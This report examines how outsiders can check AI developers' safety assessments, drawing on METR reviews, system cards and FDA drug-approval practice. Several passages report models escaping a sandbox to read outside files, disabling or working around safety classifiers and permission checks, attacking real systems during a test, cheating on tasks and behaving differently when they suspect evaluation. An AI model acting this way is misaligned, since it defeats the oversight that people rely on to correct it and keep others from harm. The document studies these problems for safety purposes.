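# Checking AI Developers' Safety Assessments: Government Verification, Third-Party Evaluation and Binding Standards

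## Who assesses AI safety today and why outsiders want to check

An AI safety assessment is a developer's documented judgement of the risks of a model or system, together with the tests and safeguards that support it. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produce one for most of their major models. A typical assessment covers whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it might break into computer networks without being told to. Almost all the evidence comes from the company that built the model and hopes to sell it. Outsiders do some testing, mostly at the developer's invitation. Neither US nor EU law requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

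The debate over who should check developers' safety assessments is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the state of the art. It argues that these systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

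### One model, from training to release

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in the late summer of 2026, is a good model to follow, because several different parties had a hand in testing it or wanted one. (Anthropic sells its top models in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos, the same underlying model, goes to organisations that apply for it for cybersecurity or biomedical work.)

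During training, the developer and the people it hires test the model. Anthropic listed the usual stages in the documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview: training, work by crowd workers, repeated evaluations, external testing, and then the decision on release. Developers hire crowd workers, often through contractors, to compare a model's answers and try to provoke bad ones.

Outsiders get involved near the end. The best documented is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR had ten business days of access through an API, which lets outside software send prompts to a model and receive its answers (METR, 2026). Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR relied mainly on this information and on what it already knew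 about earlier models, and supplemented them with a small number of its own tests. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

Another outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during tests, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic disclosed the incident and itself rated the severity as low.

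Government testers also depend on the developer for access. Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5, but decided on its own to release the next model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to the institute, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had paused some external cybersecurity evaluations after an incident during testing, but eWeek did not say why the company treated the two models differently.

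For the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September, using a snapshot it elsewhere labels "early". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the finished product almost seven weeks later, on 9 November. Readers of the summary cannot tell what changed in between.

### What the terms mean

An *evaluation* measures some property of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. *Verification* is narrower and checks whether a specific claim, such as a stated amount of training compute, is true. People often confuse the two. METR tested how far another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, might speed up AI research, but METR (2026) said the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies. An outside evaluation therefore does not necessarily confirm that the company kept its own rules.

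An *audit* is a structured examination in which outsiders use non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing, by their full definition, did not yet exist, though they counted a few reviews as early examples.

A *system card* is a technical report on how a developer built, tested and deployed a system, and it contains most of the published safety evidence. System cards vary enough that outsiders now study them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared Anthropic's documentation with OpenAI's and Google's to see how verifiable it was, but did not test any of the models. A *frontier framework* is a developer's published protocol for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy.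 Several US states now require developers to publish such frameworks, and the EU has its own reporting rules.

A *binding standard* is a safety requirement that developers must meet by law. A company cannot rewrite a statute when it becomes inconvenient, as it can with its own framework.

In a first-party assessment, the developer examines its own system. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a business tie to the developer, such as a customer inspecting a supplier or a contractor that helped build the system. A third-party evaluation is done by a body that is neither the developer nor its contractor for building the system. METR is a third party in this sense, but readers can't tell from that label how much METR could see or whether the company had a chance to edit the text.

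### Why outsiders want to check

A developer knows far more about its AI system than anyone else. It holds the model's internal parameters, the training records and the logs of internal use, and it employs many of the people who could interpret them. Hatheway (2026) says in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessors usually work with a fraction of a developer's computing budget and staff, and their assessments rarely last more than a few weeks.

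The developer also gains from a favourable finding, since a bad result can delay a launch while competitors go ahead. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. Assessments can go wrong even when everyone is honest, because close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts and a team that wants to ship has an incentive to interpret ambiguous results favourably.

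Outside reviewers can bring expertise that helps them judge a developer's evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report, and METR reviewed the part on AI research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case rested on a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, the coarseness of its questions and their framing, and thought the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. The report's conclusion could still have been right. But unlike most readers of a risk report, METR had done its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind.

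A developer can also control what others see of an outside assessment. In October 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, with much deeper access than it had for the model tests. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other developers. METR still had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

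Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another of Anthropic's risk reports in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither, but the reviewers had only Anthropic's own report to work from.

Developers do publish some unfavorable findings. In its Mythos 5.1 assessment, for example, Anthropic reported that the model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. But readers see only the unfavorable findings a company chooses to publish, and they have no way to learn whether it left out others.

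### Why publishing more is not enough

Making companies publish more would help, up to a point. Brundage and colleagues accept that there are legitimate reasons for withholding some information, but they think those reasons fall far short of explaining the present gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by a group that the state's governor asked for advice, also put disclosure near the centre of its plan. It recommended that policymakers set clear standards for what companies must publish and, under the motto "trust but verify", called for independent checks on safety claims.

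Some facts should stay private, because a complete description of how a safeguard blocks questions about weapons would also show people how to get around it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reason for withholding information, along with the commercial sensitivity of details about computing power and training. The second reason is more convenient for the company than the first, and an outsider would need access to the full text to tell which one applies to a particular redaction.

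Publishing the evidence would not make it easy to interpret, either. In the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic stated that its monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know what the monitor looked at and how often it misses sandbagging. Raw logs would not settle the matter for most people, and they might not settle it for specialists. Much of the redacted evidence in METR's October study had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about it.

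This is the argument for letting a few qualified outsiders see what the public cannot. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to that of its own employees, a decision that applied only to that company and that evaluator.

### Three remedies that depend on each other

Proposals to improve on this arrangement mostly combine government checks of developers' claims, evaluations by independent parties, and legal requirements for developers.

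Suppose a developer states that its safeguards refuse 99 per cent of requests for help with making a dangerous pathogen. If government checking is the only remedy, officials rerun the company's test, get the same result and confirm the claim. But the test contained only blunt questions in plain English, and nobody has tested other kinds of request. There is also no rule on whether one failure in a hundred is acceptable. The developer can also make next year's check easier by claiming less. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company whose only claim, true but worthless, is that it "thought about safety before deploying this system".

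Suppose independent evaluation is the only check, and an outside team gets dangerous answers from a model 40 per cent of the time by disguising its requests as questions about vaccine research. The developer may well fix the problem. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which government testers found flaws and developers dealt with them before release. But the developer may also release the model unchanged and pick a different team next time.

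A legal requirement is not enough if nobody outside the company checks compliance. If a statute required models to refuse 99 per cent of harmful requests, a developer could write a test that its own model would pass and file the result. Officials would have no way of knowing what the test had measured.

People disagree about how to divide the work. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of it under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and because they don't want to concentrate so much power in one institution. Hatheway prefers a network of university and nonprofit institutes funded from outside the industry. Illinois has already passed a law mandating audits. The federal government has stayed with voluntary arrangements. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that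 the White House had completed a framework for testing advanced models. A month later the text was still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The medical comparison and the main public bodies

Drugs and medical devices are the usual comparison because their makers are in much the same position as AI developers. A drug company runs or pays for most of the trials of its own product and stands to earn a great deal if they go well, so regulators set rules for that evidence and review it before the drug goes on sale. For devices, the requirements also rise with the product's risk and depend on its intended use. Brundage and colleagues trace the US drug rules to disasters. Compulsory approval followed the deaths of more than 100 people from a sulfanilamide medicine in 1937, and the later requirement to prove that drugs work followed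 thalidomide. The analogy is imperfect because a pill stays the same after approval and has few uses, while developers keep changing their models and customers use them in almost every industry.

Four public bodies matter most here. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's AI testing centre and was formerly called CAISI and the US AI Safety Institute. It works through voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release when developers agree. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices, and is the only one of the four that can routinely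 keep a product off the market until it has reviewed the evidence.

CAISSI is poorly placed to do all that is expected of it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, and reported that it had no permanent leader. Former officials said the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre still does technical work, including a chemistry-risk benchmark with the company Scale AI that FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described in October. But it no longer publishes its findings on how particular models perform. According to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026), the reported order to stop came in June or earlier. By contrast, a federal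 agency runs its own crash tests on cars and publishes the results for American buyers.

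## What a developer's safety assessment claims and where it can be wrong

A safety assessment is an argument with four steps. The developer identifies a way the model could cause serious harm, tests how much the model could contribute to that harm, tests the safeguards against it, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report follows roughly this order for each threat. If any step fails, the conclusion is unsupported, even if the other three are sound.

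The chemical and biological part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a typical example. It uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5.

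| Link | Anthropic's claim | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The dangers to test for are help for novices with known weapons and a substitute for experts on new ones | The threats Anthropic considered and dropped, and advice from people who know how real attackers work |
| Capability test | In human-run trials and automated biology tests, the model fell short of replacing rare experts | The tasks, transcripts and scores, the exact model version, and a copy without safeguards for repeating the tests |
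| Safeguard test | Fable 5's biological safeguards are good enough for Fable 5.1 | Results of attacks on the new model, and evidence that the safeguards run everywhere the model does |
| Judgement | The remaining risk is acceptable (implied by the release) | The result that would have changed the decision, in writing, from before the tests |

The judgement is probably the hardest step to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the same part of the next model's system card. Anthropic had given teams 16 hours to work on difficult scientific scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher number would have met the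 threshold. Without an answer, a checker could confirm every score and still not know whether the conclusion follows from them.

The 5.1 card has a similar problem. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a variant of the model without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models from each other and used simulated people as targets. Those criticisms are reasonable, but a checker would want to know whether Anthropic had made them before it saw the score.

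### How individual links fail

A capability test can only reveal what the testers manage to get out of the model. Drawing out a model's capabilities is usually called *elicitation*, and it can include giving the model tools, better instructions or extra training. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) warns that weak elicitation produces false negatives, where the model fails a task and the testers wrongly conclude that it can't do it. For misuse, the paper suggests giving testers an advantage over real attackers. Testers could retrain the model and use versions without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access.

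A checker would therefore need to know exactly which version each test used. Anthropic is not entirely clear about this. In the summary of the 5.1 card, it says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable, but when explaining its choice of versions for testing, it says Mythos 5.1 has none. If the model still refused some questions about weapons, its score would understate its capability.

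Effort matters just as much in tests of safeguards. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, against the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It also built an automated attacker and tested it on the same eight questions against three generations of classifier. In an update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reported that the automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The attacker needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Judging the classifiers by the bounties alone would have overstated their strength.

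Selective reporting is harder to detect, because the evidence is missing. A developer can run twenty tests and publish only the twelve that went well. Reports can also be incomplete by accident. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had got into real computer systems during security tests, and disclosed three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company found these transcripts only while assembling material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

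Some claims are too vague to verify. Anthropic wrote in the 5.1 card that it had not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for Fable 5.1. That could be true even if nobody had looked very hard. To judge how much it means, an outsider would have to know who looked, for how long and with what access. Anthropic also raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk, the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". The change shows that the company now considers the risk higher, but an outsider can't test either label without knowing what observation would count against it.

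The tested version may also differ from the deployed one. Anthropic says it used the final snapshots of the 5.1 models unless it specified otherwise, which is good practice and fairly easy to confirm by comparing files. But external evaluators also tested different iterations for it, so their findings need separate checks. The documents can change too. METR wrote two reviews of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, one of the text it had received and one of the revised text it expected the company to publish. METR recommended that readers use the first review.

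### Abstraction errors

Even an accurate finding can mislead people who apply it too broadly. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, which means treating a partial or simplified unit of analysis, such as one component, as enough to judge the risk of a whole system or company. They describe four forms.

*Portfolio blindness* means examining the most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. A developer has many models and versions at once, including internal research models, previews for partners and custom versions for particular customers. For example, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A test of the public product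 during those eleven months could have been accurate without revealing the gap.

*Configuration drift* happens when the model stays the same but the software and instructions around it change. Developers adjust filters, connect new tools, and rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. Small changes can matter a lot. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. A result from the website therefore may not apply to a business that uses the same model with its own prompt, and last month's result may not apply to either if the configuration has changed since.

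Brundage and colleagues call the third form *non-compositional safety and security*, which means that a system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm when software lets it use tools over many steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. Tests of components can therefore understate or overstate the risk of the whole system. In April 2026, three days after the date on its risk document for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its simulated attacks had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.

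*Boundary mismatch* is a security problem in which a company protects its public product well but leaves the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, easier to steal. A thief with the weights can run the model without the company's filters, which makes tests of those filters irrelevant. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier developers have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

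One proposal is to audit the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. This would catch errors that a model test can't, but it takes far more access and time, and it isn't always necessary. If a hospital wants to know whether one product leaks patient data, a test of that product as the hospital uses it may be enough. It would be a mistake, though, to cite the result as evidence that the developer is safe.

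### What a run of clean tests can prove

Even if a model refuses all 300 harmful requests that testers send it, the result supports only a modest claim about its safety.

Call the true failure rate p. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

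(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/300, so the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, but nothing stronger. A model that fails on average once in every 200 requests would still pass all 300 trials about 22 per cent of the time. With one failure in 300 trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/300, or 1.6 per cent.

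A 1 per cent failure rate may be acceptable for a minor harm, such as a rude reply, but it is a weak guarantee against help with a biological weapon. If 1,000 people each made one serious attempt, about ten would succeed. One person who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, and experts would have to confirm that the requests were realistic and the answers harmless.

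Large samples from real use help measure rare behaviour, but a reported rate is not enough on its own. Anthropic reported that, in internal use, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with those checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions (single model outputs) that the company monitored. A test that found no cases would need about 30,000 independent trials to support a rate that low. Even so, a rate of 0.01 per cent would mean 10,000 cases in 100 million completions. To interpret the reported rate, a checker would need the number of completions and, as with the claim about sandbagging, the monitor's miss rate.

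The 3/n rule also assumes independent trials, and safety tests often violate that assumption. If the 300 requests are ten questions with 30 rewordings each, and the model treats all rewordings of a question alike, the testers have only ten independent trials, and the bound is about 26 per cent. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30 per cent because it is less accurate for small n.) Real cases usually fall between full independence and identical responses within each group. A standard correction from survey statistics divides n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation within a group. With 30 rewordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the bound is around 15 per cent.

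Adding a second safeguard has the same problem. Two filters that each miss 1 per cent of dangerous requests would together miss only 0.01 per cent if their failures were unrelated. But if the same unusual requests get past both, the second filter adds very little protection.

Attackers look for a weak spot rather than picking requests at random, and once they find one, they use it repeatedly and may tell others. A low average failure rate on a fixed set of questions is therefore weak evidence of how the model will handle the worst question a determined person could find. For rare and severe harms, a developer needs more than trials without failures. It also needs evidence about what the model can do without safeguards, how hard skilled people have tried to break those safeguards, and how quickly the developer would notice a breach.

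### When a model suspects a test

All of these calculations assume that the model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use, an assumption that has become harder to defend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

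Passing a safety test is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have failed it. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 per cent of real situations. If it behaved the same way in tests, its chance of passing 300 independent trials would be about one in five million. But if it recognised every test and behaved well in each, it would always pass, and the testers would learn nothing about its ordinary behaviour, however many more trials of the same kind they ran.

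However, a model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently, and evidence on how much behaviour changes is still limited and mixed. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, it found signs that treating the situation as a test had influenced a substantive choice, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

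In an outside experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task on which it tended to cheat, then told it in an added line that the task was part of a test of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a few days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

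In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. A correct description of the aim and an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A test can therefore make a model look worse than it is as well as better, so a developer can't assume that its results err on the side of caution. OpenAI has started to track the gap directly, which seems to me the right response.

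*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. The paper studies an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's systems during a UK government security test. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

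### Making developers state their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that regulators require developers to list and defend the assumptions behind their tests. They identify three main assumptions for an existing model: the developer has considered all the relevant threats, the test tasks are good proxies for the dangerous tasks, and the testers have brought out the model's full abilities.

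Failure on a test task is reassuring only if anyone who could do the dangerous thing could also pass the test. To rely on the Mythos 5.2 trials, Anthropic would have to argue that teams whose plans scored no more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility after 16 hours would not do much better with six months. That may be true, but it is a separate claim that biologists could examine.

Predicting the risks of future models takes further assumptions. Developers look for warning signs, meaning weaker abilities that should appear before a dangerous one, and plan to stop or add protections when they see them. This works only if the weaker ability does come first and the gap is long enough to run a test in between. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet predict the size of that gap or be sure there is one.

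Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the list unless doing so is itself dangerous, and that independent experts review the justifications. Development of high-risk systems would stop if tests showed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. They think developers might be able to justify the assumptions about misuse by people, whose methods experts can study, but they see no clear way at present to justify those about harm by AI systems acting on their own. A regulator who applied the second condition strictly would therefore halt some development even without any sign of danger. People who think catastrophe is unlikely will find that excessive, but they could still support requiring disclosure without requiring developers to stop.

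If disclosure is the only requirement, a company can fill the list with standard phrases. Reviewers would need the power to reject a justification and some agreement on what counts as adequate. Disclosure is still useful without these, because later evidence can clearly contradict a written assumption. A developer that had declared in 2024 that its models behave the same way in tests as in use would now have to withdraw the claim or support it with measurements.

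## How drug regulators check evidence that companies produce

Drug companies already follow a rule similar to the one Barnett and Thiergart propose for AI. Before a large trial, a company writes down what it will measure and what would count as success. Afterwards, it gives each patient's results to a regulator that can refuse to let it sell the drug. The FDA has had most of these powers since 1962, so researchers have had decades to study how well they work.

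### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, dissolved the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. No law required a safety test, and the company did not do one. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the product contained alcohol, and it did not. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But if officials raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

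Thalidomide exposed the gaps in that law. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept asking the US applicant for better evidence, and the sedative was still off the American market when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. But the company had legally given the pills to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental drug. The 1962 amendments gave the FDA control over human trials and stronger powers of inspection. They also required well-controlled studies showing that a drug works and replaced the automatic go-ahead with explicit approval.

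### One drug, from first dose to label

Apixaban, a blood thinner that Bristol Myers Squibb and Pfizer sell as Eliquis, is a useful example because its application had problems before it was approved.

A company needs the FDA's permission before it gives a new drug to anyone. It submits its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first trial, and it may start after 30 days unless officials object. Officials can also stop a trial later with a *clinical hold* if they have a safety concern or the data are insufficient. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (Ulrich and Lurie, 2025) reports that the agency does not release the safety or efficacy information behind a hold. Another company testing a similar molecule may therefore never learn of the problem.

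Human testing usually has three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 provides the main evidence, usually by comparing the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Apixaban's largest phase 3 trial, ARISTOTLE, compared it with the older drug warfarin in about 18,000 patients with an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes.

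A trial's *primary endpoint* is the outcome that decides whether it has succeeded. FDA staff and the company agree on endpoints, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that has examined the FDA as a possible model for AI regulation. A company can also ask officials to assess the full design of a planned trial. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* sets a target of answering 90 per cent of these requests within 45 days.

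Choosing the endpoint in advance stops a company from picking whichever result looks best. If a company tests a useless drug on ten independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With twenty outcomes, it rises to 64 per cent. Outsiders can look up many trials in a public registry, but they can see the minutes of the company's meetings with the FDA only if the agency approves the drug.

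The company then files its application, which covers the drug's chemistry, manufacture, pharmacology and clinical results. Officials take up to 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review. If it isn't, they send a refuse-to-file letter with their reasons. Ulrich and Lurie cite an FDA analysis of 103 such letters from 2008 to 2017. Companies had made 15.5 per cent of the letters public and disclosed 5.4 per cent of the 644 reasons in them.

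For drugs with a new active ingredient, the FDA then aims to decide on priority applications within six months and on others within ten. During this time it will not confirm that an application exists, although companies announced 97.6 per cent of the applications they filed in 2016. Ulrich and Lurie know of no case in which the agency, during a review, publicly corrected a company that was misrepresenting its data.

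FDA statisticians receive the data on individual patients, so they can rerun a company's main analysis rather than accept its tables, and check whether the result holds under different assumptions. In the ARISTOTLE trial, fewer patients died on apixaban than on warfarin, but the difference was barely statistically significant. A trial site in China had apparently altered patient records, and without that site's patients the mortality benefit was no longer significant, according to Seife (2015), in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*. FDA officials debated whether the companies should be allowed to claim the benefit, and Seife found none of that debate in the medical literature.

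The public rarely sees anything close to this level of detail. By April 2021 the FDA had proactively released clinical summary data for one product, while the European Medicines Agency had done so for 147. The FDA posts its own reviews after approval, but critics say dissenting reviewers' views can get lost in the integrated template it now uses.

Inspectors also visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trial. Over several days they check that patients gave consent and that staff followed the protocol. They may compare a doctor's notes with the figures that went to the company, which can reveal fabrication that no analysis of the submitted data would catch. The FDA typically excludes data from a site that receives the worst of three grades, "official action indicated". About 2 per cent of 644 inspections in the 2013 fiscal year resulted in that grade.

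For a minority of drugs, the FDA then consults an advisory committee of outside experts, whose advice it can reject. The committee meets in public and may discuss large amounts of summary data that would otherwise be secret.

The final decision is either an approval or a complete response letter, which explains why the FDA will not approve the drug in its present state. The FDA sent such a letter for apixaban in June 2012, asking for more information on how the companies had managed and verified the ARISTOTLE data. It approved the drug that December, with a label that mentioned the lower death rate. The FDA approved 76 per cent of priority applications and 68 per cent of standard ones filed in fiscal 2024 in the first round of review, according to preliminary figures.

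Until recently, outsiders learned the FDA's reasons for rejecting a drug only if the company chose to share them or the drug later won approval. In September 2025 the FDA released 89 rejection letters for unapproved drugs and said it would publish new ones as it issued them. Ulrich and Lurie welcome this but think the agency should first have changed its regulations, which still treat unapproved applications as confidential.

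When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves a label that sets out the drug's uses, doses and warnings, and limits what the company can claim in advertising. Companies must keep reporting on safety, doctors can report suspected side effects, and the FDA searches health records for signs of harm. For drugs with serious risks, the FDA can also require special precautions, such as training for prescribers. The companies' progress reports on these precautions are not routinely public. Researchers had to use freedom-of-information requests to discover that the precautions for opioids had serious limitations.

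A pill also stays the same after approval partly because the company needs permission to change it. In fiscal 2025, the FDA received 1,667 requests for manufacturing changes that needed its approval in advance and 1,787 for changes that did not need it.

### What readers of the antidepressant literature missed

Because companies must tell the FDA beforehand about every trial they intend to use for approval, the agency's files include trials that nobody published. In 2008 Turner and colleagues used those files to test the medical literature on antidepressants. They took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, with 12,564 patients and 12 drugs, and looked for the matching journal articles. *Reporting bias in medical research* summarises what they found:

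| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 results, or 94 per cent, appeared positive, whereas the FDA judged 51 per cent of all the trials positive. The drugs' average effect also looked 32 per cent larger in the articles than in the FDA's data.

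The distortion varied a lot between drugs. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the effect calculated from FDA data was smaller than the published one for every drug, by 10 per cent for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41 per cent for nefazodone. The paper also found that the usual visual check for missing studies, a plot of each trial's result against its precision, did not suggest a problem for any of the 12 drugs, so readers of the published articles could not have used it to tell that studies were missing.

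*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the comparison to 105 trials by adding newer drugs, and showed how failed trials can be published as successes. In ten cases, the article left out unfavourable outcomes or presented a secondary outcome as the primary one. FDA reviewers could detect this because they had the original protocols. Five more articles reported a negative result accurately in the text but claimed in the abstract that the treatment worked.

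This is strong evidence that a regulator with the full record reaches different conclusions from readers who depend on what companies choose to publish. It does not show that the drugs were useless. The FDA approved all twelve, and it has traditionally asked for two convincing trials, which a drug can have even if several of its other trials failed. Some critics think that standard is too lenient, but the FDA at least knows about the failed trials when it decides.

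In the meantime, what the FDA knew did little to help patients and doctors. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, a separate analysis of six antidepressants, relied on agency reviews obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The material still lacked the average change in patients' symptoms for nine trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit.

### Misconduct that inspectors found and journals did not report

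Seife worked in the other direction, from bad inspections to published articles. The study used FDA documents from 1998 to 2013 about 421 inspections that received the worst grade. The documents mentioned roughly 600 trials, but the agency had blacked out so much that Seife could identify only 101. Journals had published results from 68 of these, and Seife could link a specific violation to 57 of the 68.

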